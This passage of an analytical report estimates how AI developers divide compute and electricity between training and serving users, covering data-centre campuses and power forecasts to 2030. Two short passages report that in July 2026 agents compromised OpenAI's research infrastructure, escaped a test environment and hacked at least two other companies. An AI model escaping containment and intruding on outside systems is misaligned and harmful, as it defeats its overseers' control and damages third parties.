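OpenAI had much more power than that for serving users. It had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and about 0.69 GW of that would have been for inference if inference's share of capacity matched its 36% share of the Microsoft bill. At an average draw of 65%, those chips would have used 0.45 GW. Text prompts therefore account for at most about a third of OpenAI's inference, or a tenth on Aczel and colleagues' estimate. People would have had to send ChatGPT 32 billion prompts a day, at 0.34 watt-hours each, to use the full 0.45 GW.

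Comparing costs gives a similar result. A prompt that uses 0.34 watt-hours occupies an H100 drawing 1.1 kW for about 1.1 seconds, which costs 0.06 cents at $2 an hour. Ten billion such prompts a day would cost $2.3 billion a year, or 37% of the $6.05 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI for cost of revenue. An error in the capacity figure is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

Much of the gap probably comes from work other than short chats. Companies pay to use the models in their own software, and people ask for images, video and long pieces of reasoning. Coding agents call a model many times while they read files, edit them and run tests. At Anthropic, customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%, according to Sacra. In one biology project, about 950 of Anthropic's agents processed 210 million tokens in 21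 hours. If a short chat takes 500 tokens, that equals the tokens in 420,000 chats, although much of what agents process is text they read, which takes less compute per token than text they write.

The median prompt can also be a poor guide to the average, because the median doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If 19 out of 20 prompts used 0.24 watt-hours each and the other used 20 watt-hours, the average would be about 1.2 watt-hours, five times the median. Altman's figure is an average, but it predates many of the longer tasks people now give ChatGPT.

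Spare capacity may explain some of the remaining gap. If inference servers run at 20% of their maximum computing output, as Smith and colleagues assume, they would draw 36% of their power capacity on average instead of 65%. OpenAI's inference would then use 0.25 GW, and 10 billion prompts a day would account for more than half of that. Whether this narrows the gap depends on whether the per-prompt figures already include a share of the idle servers' electricity.

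Estimating inference from text prompts would overstate training's share. Running at 65% of capacity, OpenAI's development chips would have used about 0.79 GW, compared with 0.14 GW for prompts. Development would then account for 85% of the total, instead of the 64% that the Microsoft bill suggests.

### A working division for the five frontier developers

OpenAI and Anthropic had just under half of the five frontier developers' compute at the end of 2025. The share of their compute used for development that year averaged 62%, weighted by each company's compute. No similar accounts exist for Google DeepMind, Meta's lab or SpaceXAI. Combining the conflicting estimates of how much of Google's compute DeepMind uses would imply that 87% of DeepMind's compute goes to development, which is hard to believe given that Google's Gemini app has over a billion monthly users.

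Development took an estimated 60% of the five developers' compute in 2025, with a range of 50% to 75%. If final training runs were a tenth of development, they took 6% of the developers' compute. Combining the lowest estimates for both shares gives 2.5%, and combining the highest gives 15%.

At the working ratio, training chips draw 1.25 times as much power as inference chips, so development's 60% of compute uses 65% of the electricity. The lower and upper limits of the ratio, 0.9 and 2.3, give 57% and 78%.

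| Use | Share of the developers' compute | Share of their electricity | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 6% | 7% | 2% |
| Other development | 54% | 59% | 21% |
| Serving users | 40% | 35% | 15% |

*How the five frontier developers divided their compute in 2025, by central estimate. Figures are rounded, and final runs and other development have the same power ratio.*

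Frontier developers therefore used about 23% of the world's AI compute for development, compared with 19% if we assume an even split. If everyone else used 30–40% of their compute for training, all training accounted for 41–48% of the world's AI compute. That total is close to McKinsey's 52.5%, but frontier developers' final training runs make up only about 2 percentage points of it.

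## Classifying work that mixes training and inference

In the central estimate for 2025, the five frontier developers used 54% of their compute for development other than final training runs. Much of this work involves running a model without changing it, which an engineer would call inference. Whether this work is counted as training or inference can change a developer's measured training share by tens of percentage points.

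A training calculation adjusts the model, while an inference calculation only runs it. These two categories used to be enough because a final training run consisted almost entirely of training calculations, which is no longer the case. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used 100 times as much compute to pre-train most language models as to post-train them.

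### Reinforcement learning

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to write new attempts at its tasks after every adjustment. Pre-training uses existing text, so it avoids this step.

Writing the attempts usually takes most of the training time. It took at least 50% for a small model in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), an average of 65% across four algorithms in *SRT* (2026), and over 70% in *ROSE* (2026). The share rises with the length of the attempts. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it rose for two models from 37% and 23% in a short early stage to 81% and 87% once the models reasoned at length.

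All these models are far smaller than frontier models, but frontier models probably generate longer attempts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* guesses that one attempt at a task near the limit of a model's abilities could take over a million tokens. If the score is only pass or fail, the model learns at most one bit from it. A share of 70% therefore seems a reasonable working figure, and may be too low for agents trained on long tasks.

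According to Epoch AI, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT had taken more than the one before. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer that would previously have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

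OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because doing so would have required more experiments and more post-training data, and it faced pressure from competitors to release a model soon. Total development compute probably still rose, since OpenAI's projected spending on it grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Counting only the flagship model's final run would therefore show training shrinking in a year when projected development spending nearly doubled.

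Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started with a hundredth of pre-training's compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year, because post-training would by then take up much of the budget. It also forecast that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

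Evidence from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning kept growing, but frontier developers do not publish how much of their compute it uses. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe the labs as focused on expanding it. The clearest claim is about the coding software company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the underlying model. Digital Applied is a marketing agency, so this is weak evidence. The CantoneseLLM project used 1,697 chip-hours for reinforcement learning and 327 for all its other training, but it started from pre-trained models.

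An accountant would record all of this as research and development, as MiniMax and Z.ai did when they reported their compute by purpose. An engineer would call the attempts inference. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory speed limits them, as it does when a model serves users, and *NgramRL* (2026) describes training systems that run them on separate inference software. A regulator would probably classify them as the accountant does, because a limit that excluded the attempts would miss most of the compute in this stage.

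### Synthetic data

Developers also use existing models to write text, solutions or conversations, then train other models on the results. The chips do only inference until that training begins.

Nobody publishes how much compute this takes, but the three-to-one ratio of training to inference operations per token allows a rough estimate. If a model generates a whole data set for another model of the same size, generating the data takes a third as many operations as training on it once. If the generating model is ten times larger, it takes over three times as many. In that case the difference in chip time would be even greater, since Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve less of their peak speed in inference than in training.

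An accountant would again classify the work as research and development, and an engineer would classify it as inference. A regulator faces a harder question, which Epoch AI raises. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, should the small model's training compute include the compute that trained the large one? Including it might make sense when judging whether a single model exceeds a limit, but in an electricity total it would count the same chip-hours twice.

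The work may also appear in another company's accounts. For example, the exchanges that MiniMax allegedly extracted from Claude would be synthetic data for MiniMax, but they would have been produced on Anthropic's chips, and Anthropic would presumably have recorded the cost as serving customers. At 0.34 watt-hours each, 13 million exchanges would have used only 4.4 MWh, about as much as a 9 MW data centre uses in half an hour.

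### Experiments and evaluation

Most experiments are small training runs that developers use to test an idea before using it in a large run. Evaluations are pure inference, because researchers are only testing a finished or partly trained model. Experiments and evaluations are hard to separate in practice because researchers evaluate a model repeatedly while they train it.

Experiments and evaluations probably account for much of the nine-tenths of development compute that does not go to final runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but does not give the size of those experiments. Failed runs also add to the total. The CantoneseLLM project used 775 chip-hours on failed reinforcement learning attempts, nearly half as many as it used on successful ones.

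An accountant would classify all of this as research and development, while an engineer would divide it by type of calculation and a regulator might divide it by purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Over the next two and a half weeks, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements. A regulator might well want to exempt these experiments from a cap, even though they involved training a frontier model.

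### Agents that do the developer's own work

AI agents now write much of an AI developer's code, fix its infrastructure and monitor its training runs. OpenAI's researchers used them mainly for code in January 2026 and have since used them more for troubleshooting and monitoring. The chips running these agents do the same work as when a customer uses a coding agent. Any experiment an agent starts uses additional compute.

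This use is growing faster than any other work considered here. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Edelman and Emberson, October 2026) reported that OpenAI researchers' use, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month. Willison (2026) read the median researcher's daily use from OpenAI's chart as about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reported $2,400 for October, about what monthly doubling would predict.

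Higher prices cannot explain most of this growth, because the volume of text grew at a similar rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, a doubling every five or six weeks.

Electricity use has probably grown more slowly than the capacity to run agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Prices are a poor guide to the resources used. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes 100 coding agents that cost $1.3 million in a month but could have cost $300,000 with optimisation.

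The prices still allow a rough estimate of size. In August the median researcher used over $600 a day and the top tenth used over $7,000, so the average was at least $940, or 1.6 times the median. If that ratio still held in October, 1,000 researchers would use at least $900 million a year over 250 working days. That is about 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend on compute in 2026.

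OpenAI's cost would be lower than the price. At 18 cents per dollar, the most Anthropic can have spent on serving customers in early 2026, the share would be about 0.3%. Agents were therefore probably still a small part of OpenAI's compute in October, but three more months of doubling would raise these figures to 3–15% per 1,000 researchers.

An accountant would probably classify an agent's work by the department that uses it. Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in November, and that use would count as administration. An engineer would call all agent work inference. A regulator could reasonably call research agents part of development, but a limit on training compute would not stop anyone from using them.

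### How relabelling changes the training share

Halden, the hypothetical developer, has a million chips and uses half of them for development. Suppose reinforcement learning, in both experiments and final runs, occupies 300,000 of those 500,000 chips, and that generating attempts takes 70% of that chip time.

| Work | Chips | By purpose | By computing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 500,000 | Inference | Inference |
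| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 210,000 | Training | Inference |
| Rest of reinforcement learning | 90,000 | Training | Training |
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and experiments with them | 130,000 | Training | Training |
| Synthetic data, evaluation and internal agents | 70,000 | Training | Inference |
| Training's share | | 50% | 22% |

*Halden's chips under two definitions of training.*

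Counting only the reinforcement learning attempts as inference lowers training's share from 50% to 29%. Counting synthetic data, evaluation and agents as inference too lowers it to 22%, although every chip is still doing the same work. If reinforcement learning took a fifth of Halden's development instead of three-fifths, reclassifying the attempts would lower the share only to 43%.

The choice of classification also affects apparent trends. If Halden replaced some of its pre-training with reinforcement learning, a count by computing pattern would show inference growing even if Halden had no new customers. Forecasts that inference will overtake training may partly reflect this shift if they count reinforcement learning attempts as inference.

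Classifying work by purpose is the best way to find out what a cap would remove. The attempts in a final run are made only to train the model, so they would stop if the run did. The estimate that development takes 60% of frontier developers' compute already classifies compute by purpose, because it comes from company accounts. The scope of the cap then determines which parts of development to include. Internal agents are best counted separately, since they could continue under almost any limit on training.

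The use of chips can change quickly, though. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models in development took up about 85% of the difference. By these figures, the total across all models fell by only about 2%. A cap that covered only the most capable models could likewise shift chips to other development work without reducing the total much.

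Classifying work by its computing pattern is better for questions about hardware and electrical load. Generating attempts during training needs fast memory, and a chip may draw less power while it waits for data. If two-fifths of development ran at the same power as serving users, development's share of frontier developers' electricity would fall from 65% to 63%, a change well within the estimate's uncertainty.

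The load still differs from that of serving users. Researchers can schedule attempts at any hour, but a few long ones delay each step. In *ROSE*, three-quarters of attempts finished within the first 30% of the generation stage, which can leave chips idle towards the end. Larger batches help. In *BroRL* (2025), generating 512 attempts per task instead of 16 nearly doubled the number completed each second. *ROSE* proposes another remedy, generating attempts on chips that also serve users. A meter at such a site could not show how much of the electricity went to training.

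## Measuring the largest training runs and the sites that host them

The estimates so far start from totals and divide them up. Analysts can also start from individual runs and sites, because a few developers have disclosed how many chips they used and satellites can photograph the buildings. This gives a separate check on how much electricity final training runs use.

### The power and energy of one run

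Two formulas give a run's peak power and its energy:

peak power = chips × rated power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead

energy = peak power × hours × average draw as a fraction of peak

Server overhead accounts for the electricity used by the rest of the server and the network equipment. Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, is the best public example. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours.

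| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, at full power | 700 W each | 172 GWh |
| Rest of the servers and the network | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and electrical losses | × 1.2 | 420 GWh |
| Average draw instead of peak | × about ¾ | about 310 GWh |

*Electricity used to train Grok 4, by Epoch AI's method.*

According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with Epoch AI, xAI doubled its Colossus 1 site in Memphis from 100,000 to 200,000 chips, and it is unclear how many were online when it trained Grok 4. The number doesn't change the energy used, because half as many chips would have taken twice as long, but it does change the peak power. With both overheads, each H100 needs about 1.7 kW at peak. The run would therefore have lasted 102 days and peaked at about 170 MW with 100,000 chips, or lasted 51 days and peaked at about 340 MW with 200,000.

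The chip-hours are the least reliable input. Epoch AI estimated them from what it knew about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague statements about how much it had scaled up. The other inputs matter less. A facility overhead of 1.4, Epoch AI's default for sites not run by the largest cloud companies, would raise the total to about 370 GWh. An average draw of 59%, as in Vercellino and colleagues' simulated training site, would lower it to about 250 GWh.

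Grok 4's final training run used 310 GWh, enough to supply about 29,000 American homes for a year at 29 kWh a day each. Ostrovsky compares it with the use of a town of 4,000 people, a smaller number because it counts all the energy Americans use, including fuel, and not just household electricity. The run used 0.2% of the 155 TWh that AI used in 2025, the same as a 35 MW load running all year.

Adding up the known runs gives a rough check on the earlier estimate that final runs took 7% of the frontier developers' electricity, or 3.5 to 4.2 TWh. *Power & grid demand*, a dashboard built on Epoch AI's data, ranks the largest recorded runs by number of operations. Grok 4 took the most, followed by GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, then GPT-5 with considerably fewer. Together these four 2025 releases took about 2.6 times as many operations as Grok 4 alone. At Grok 4's energy per operation, they would have used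 0.8 TWh, some of it in 2024.

All four runs belong to OpenAI or SpaceXAI, which had 38% of the five developers' compute. If the other three developers trained in proportion to their compute, the total would be about 2 TWh, or 1.3% of AI's electricity. This is half the earlier estimate, though still within its range. Counting the many smaller models and updates missing from the list would close some of the gap, but SpaceXAI probably uses an unusually large share of its compute for final runs, and adjusting for that would widen it. Final runs are therefore more likely to use less than 7% of the developers' electricity than more.

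### The forecast to 2030

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs that year each needed 100–150 MW. They expected this to rise to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. These figures are peak power for the whole facility, including cooling.

The power of the largest runs had grown about 2.2 times a year since 2018. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW in early 2023, and two years later xAI trained Grok 3 on one with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. Extending that trend gives the low end of the forecast. The rest comes from splitting growth into three factors:

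growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in hardware efficiency)

For example, if compute quadruples each year while runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year.

| Factor | Past growth per year | Assumed growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest runs | 4.2 times | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) |
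| Hardware efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of runs | 26–50% | 10–20% |
| Power | about 2.2 times | 2.6 times (2.2–2.9) |

*The factors in EPRI and Epoch AI's forecast.*

Compute is the most important factor and the hardest to predict. EPRI expects it to keep growing because models have kept improving with scale and companies have kept investing, but it expects growth to slow at some point, almost certainly by the 2030s. Colossus 1 cost an estimated $7 billion, and at the current pace of growth a training cluster could cost hundreds of billions by 2030. Better algorithms could in principle reduce the need for compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model with about 3 MW of power and a tenth of the compute of a comparable Meta model. But past efficiency gains have coincided with increases in compute, and the large American cloud companies increased their investment after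 DeepSeek's success.

The range for efficiency growth depends on which chips are counted. Efficiency improved by 26% a year across a broad set of 47 chips, and by 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips. EPRI averages the two to get 33%. The higher figure of 52% also assumes that efficiency doubles once over five years as training moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Less precise numbers let a chip do more calculations for the same power, though the gain may fall short of a full doubling in practice.

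The forecast is mostly higher than the historical trend because EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly than before. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, developers will need more chips at once, and so more power. Many recent frontier runs lasted around 100 days. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a run of more than about 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later and finished at the same time, and competition pushes developers to finish much sooner than that. EPRI therefore expects runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, reaching about 200 days in 2030 at the midpoint.

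EPRI acknowledges that this step is debatable. A developer that can't run for longer may accept less compute, and a more efficient chip might lead to a bigger run instead of one that uses less power. The 2.2-times trend doesn't depend on how these factors interact, so it is the safer of the two methods for the next few years.

The forecast implies that the largest training run will use a growing share of AI's electricity, and that a single run could matter to electricity suppliers by 2030 in a way that none does today. Dividing compute growth by efficiency growth shows the energy used by the largest run growing about threefold a year, compared with 1.5 to 2 times for AI as a whole. A run in 2030 that peaked at 4–16 GW, lasted 200 days and averaged three-quarters of its peak power would use 14–58 TWh. That is 3–12% of the 465 TWh that Spencer and Singh project for AI-focused data centres that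 year, compared with 0.2% for Grok 4.

### Checking the forecast against 2026

At the forecast's growth rates, the largest run of 2026 should have needed between 220 and 435 MW, but no run that large is on the public record. Poleg finds in *Frontier training power draw* that the largest run with a power estimate was still at just over 100 MW in August 2026, and Grok 4 was still the largest by number of operations in the mid-2026 list.

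This is weak evidence that growth has stopped. These records include a run only if someone can estimate its size, and developers have published less over time. EPRI also warned that its data lag by at least several months, because runs become known only when the models are released. Some of the pause is probably real, though. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into post-training, and other developers may have made the same choice.

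The sites are easier to check, because a developer cannot hide a campus as easily as a training run. EPRI listed several that were then under construction or planned, and they have largely kept to schedule:

| Site | Plan as EPRI described it in August 2025 | Epoch AI's later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 450 MW in 2025 | 626 MW in December 2025 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW in 2026 | 824 MW for computing equipment in November 2026, or 1.0–1.2 GW with cooling |
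| Second xAI site, Memphis | Over 1 GW, no date | 1,246 MW in November 2026 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 1.5 GW by the end of 2027 | 1,676 MW projected for January 2028 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | 1.5 GW in 2027, perhaps cancelled | 2,263 MW projected for May 2028 |

*Planned and actual capacity. Epoch AI's figures exclude cooling unless stated.*

This record is much better than that of data centre announcements in general, most likely because EPRI chose the most concrete plans. A 1 GW run would therefore already fit on one campus in late 2026, well before the forecast's date of 2028. It is less certain that anyone will train a model on that scale by then.

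Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Fairwater Wisconsin as the largest planned site in its data, at 2.3 GW. If the largest site then grew by half each year, it would pass 4 GW, the low end of the 2030 forecast, in late 2029. A single campus could therefore host a run at the low end, but a run at the high end, 16 GW, would have to use several sites at once.

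### The largest campuses

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of AI data centres from permits, company statements and satellite images of their cooling equipment. It reports IT power, the capacity available to chips and other computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20–50% to that.

| Campus | Region | Owner | Main users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis area, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
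| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Colossus 1 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 340 MW | 280,000 |

*The five largest operating AI campuses at the end of November 2026, with Colossus 1 added for comparison.*

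The ranking of the top two sites is uncertain. Three days earlier, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the difference between the two sites is well within the margin of error.

Which site is largest also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI usually groups buildings less than 10 km apart. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, describes a ranking that groups neighbouring campuses and puts Google's clusters around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio, at the top. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's sites in New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster, Ohio, had a combined 692 MW of IT power in February 2026, compared with 626 MW at New Carlisle, the largest single site at the time. A grid operator in Ohio would probably care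 more about the combined figure.

The top five campuses have 4.4 GW of IT power, which is 28% of the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's data but a smaller share of the world total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its data covered 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, from 86 sites. If the 99 sites have about as much compute per megawatt as the top five, and coverage is still about 44%, the world has around 39 million H100-equivalents. On those assumptions, the top five have about 12% of global AI compute, and Colossus 2 has just under 4%.

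Coverage has risen quickly from about 15% in November 2025, when Epoch AI tracked only 13 large US sites. The rise is mostly due to Epoch AI adding sites, so it isn't evidence that AI is becoming more concentrated. The largest site's share of the world's compute is a better measure of concentration, and it has risen only slightly since the end of 2025, when New Carlisle had about 3%.

The tracked sites are mainly in the United States, with 15 in Texas, 7 each in Ohio and Virginia, and 4 each in Nebraska and Iowa. The largest Chinese AI sites seem to be far smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. However, Epoch AI searches most thoroughly in the United States and could have missed a large site elsewhere.

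### How fast the record is growing

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record rose from 237 MW at Google's Papillion site in Nebraska in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. It grew 2.3 times a year (90% range 1.9 to 2.7), almost the same as the historical growth rate of the power used by training runs.

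The trend is based on only six records, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and capacities within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. Extending the trend to the end of November 2026 gives about 1,400 MW, slightly more than Colossus 2's 1,246 MW. The three record sites projected for 2028 would have about half the capacity the trend predicts. Across all five records that Epoch AI projected for late 2026 to 2028, capacity doubles only about every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because the figures depend on construction plans and its data may be missing some larger sites.

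Computing capacity is growing faster than power. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every 7 months*, puts its growth at a factor of 3.3 a year. Dividing that by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power gives an improvement of about 43% a year in computing per watt, close to the 40% that EPRI reports for leading chips. The two growth rates are therefore consistent, but a utility that planned its supply using the seven-month figure would greatly overestimate demand.

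### What the "training sites" run

These campuses, which news reports and forecasts often call training sites, would have far more electricity than final training runs could use. Assuming a facility overhead of 1.2 and an average draw of 70%, New Carlisle would use 7.6 TWh a year, enough for about 25 runs the size of Grok 4. The final runs of all five frontier developers in 2025 would take little more than half of that, even by the higher estimate of 4.2 TWh. Colossus 1 did host Grok 4's training, but on the same assumptions the run would account for only about an eighth of the electricity the site would use in a year at its present size.

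The term is more plausible if it includes experiments and other development. Epoch AI's site data name the users of a campus but not how they divide their chips between kinds of work, and Epoch AI notes that a site may experiment on, train and deploy models. The evidence for individual sites is uneven:

- Colossus 2 has the clearest link to training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok* reports that SpaceXAI intends it for frontier training. But it also has two outside customers, Anthropic and Cursor.
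- New Carlisle could reportedly support one enormous run at its full planned size. EPRI adds that Amazon may use it for smaller runs or inference if runs on that scale prove unnecessary, or once its chips are out of date.
- At Abilene, OpenAI is the only listed user, which leaves the question open, since OpenAI both develops models and serves over a billion people.
- Fairwater Atlanta has two users, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the site's size says little about what either could put into one run.
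- Prometheus belongs to Meta, which also needs chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

According to EPRI, a site may not keep the same purpose, because a training run lasts a few months and the chips are too expensive to leave idle afterwards. The owner moves them to other work, so a large cluster's electricity demand is fairly continuous even between training runs. Companies may also build a site larger than they need so that they have the option of a very large run.

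### The lease of Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is the best documented case of a site passing from one AI company to another. xAI built it in 2024 in a disused appliance factory, installing 100,000 H100s in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. xAI and Nvidia described it as the world's largest AI training cluster, and xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 there. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, leased all of it to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

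Anthropic said SpaceX's Colossus 1 would give it more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. The company said this would directly improve capacity for its Pro and Max subscribers, in an announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would start moving Claude inference there within days, according to the stockbroker Upstox. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) also describes the site as serving subscribers.

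IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) says instead that the capacity is for both training and inference. Anthropic's announcement doesn't rule out training, and a company could easily use the capacity for research when user demand is low. But Anthropic's own statements are better evidence of what it planned to do first, and all of them concern serving users.

SpaceXAI may have been willing to give up the site because of its hardware. Tom's Hardware says the site's mix of chips made it a poor place to train Grok. In a large training run, the chips repeatedly wait for each other, so the slowest ones slow down the rest, whereas user requests can go to separate groups of chips. The headline's claim that the site couldn't train Grok must refer to later models, since Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both trained there.

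The lease's effect on electricity use is less clear. The French news site ActuIA reports that only weeks earlier the operator had described utilisation as "embarrassingly low", at 11%. If 11% was the share of chips with work to do, the chips were drawing well under a third of their rated power, by Smith and colleagues' formula, and a busy tenant could have doubled the site's demand. If it was the share of peak computing speed that a training job achieved, the typical figure for training runs is 30–40%, according to EPRI. In that case demand might have changed little, because chips that are waiting for data can still draw a lot of power. Neither reading gives any reason to think that demand fell. The contract runs until May 2029, so the site has a paying tenant for three years after its original developer stopped needing it.

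Measured AI describes the Memphis cluster as mostly powered outside the grid, unlike New Carlisle and the Fairwater sites. Demand on local utilities may therefore be lower than the site's capacity suggests, and fuel and turbine suppliers have more at stake there than the utility does.

### Training one model across several sites

A company can train a model across several data centres if it can keep the copies of the model synchronised. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a complete copy and trains it on different examples. After each training step, the sites exchange the adjustments they have calculated, average them, and apply the same change to every copy before continuing.

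The main obstacles to splitting a training run across sites are the amount of data they must exchange and the delay. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each site sends two bytes per parameter. Each exchange is then two terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries ten terabits a second. If sites exchange data once per step and each step takes 20 seconds of computing, this makes the run 8% longer, unless the sites can compute and send data at the same time. Distance adds little, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about 5 milliseconds. It matters more when sites have to exchange data many times within a step, for instance because each one holds only part of the model. EPRI concludes that sites thousands of miles apart could stay synchronised in principle, but that delays reduce efficiency and building the fibre connections is a large project.

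Google already splits training across data centres. It trained Gemini 1.5 on groups of 4,096 chips at several sites, which Jeff Dean of the Gemini team later said were in different metropolitan areas. It has also reportedly built clusters whose sites are 15 to 50 miles apart. Other projects have trained models on computers around the world, but at a much smaller scale.

Reinforcement learning should make it easier to spread training across sites. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, and a site doing this mainly has to receive the updated model from time to time and send back text, without exchanging adjustments at every step. EPRI mentions that the infrastructure for training reasoning models may differ from pre-training clusters in a way that helps distributed training. If so, a growing part of each run could go to whichever sites have power to spare.

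So far, companies have kept building larger campuses even though they could spread training runs across several sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises an October 2025 study that outlines a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The study also predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first, which is consistent with the growth of Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene since then. EPRI suggests that good sites with adequate grid connections have not run out yet, so few developers need to take on the extra engineering of linking distant sites.

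The largest training runs could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, according to Ostrovsky. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that frontier runs would need 5 GW of networked clusters by 2027, though it gave no concrete plan for building them. Today's five largest campuses have less than 5 GW of IT power combined.

How much this relieves the grid depends on how far apart the sites are. Two campuses 30 miles apart need separate grid connections but may still rely on the same utility and power plants. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus spread the load in this limited sense. Only a run split across distant regions would divide its demand between different power systems, and it would not reduce the total. If the links between sites slowed the run, training the same model would probably take slightly more electricity because the chips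 would be on for longer.

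## Calculating how much electricity demand a cap on frontier training would remove

How much electricity demand a cap would remove depends on what the cap limits and on what happens to the chips it frees. Proposed caps take three forms. A run limit restricts the compute that any one training run may use. A development halt stops frontier developers from making more capable models, which ends their experiments as well as their final runs. A chip limit restricts the total stock of AI chips, whatever people use them for.

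Interest in such limits grew in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Companies are reluctant to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

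### What the proposals would limit

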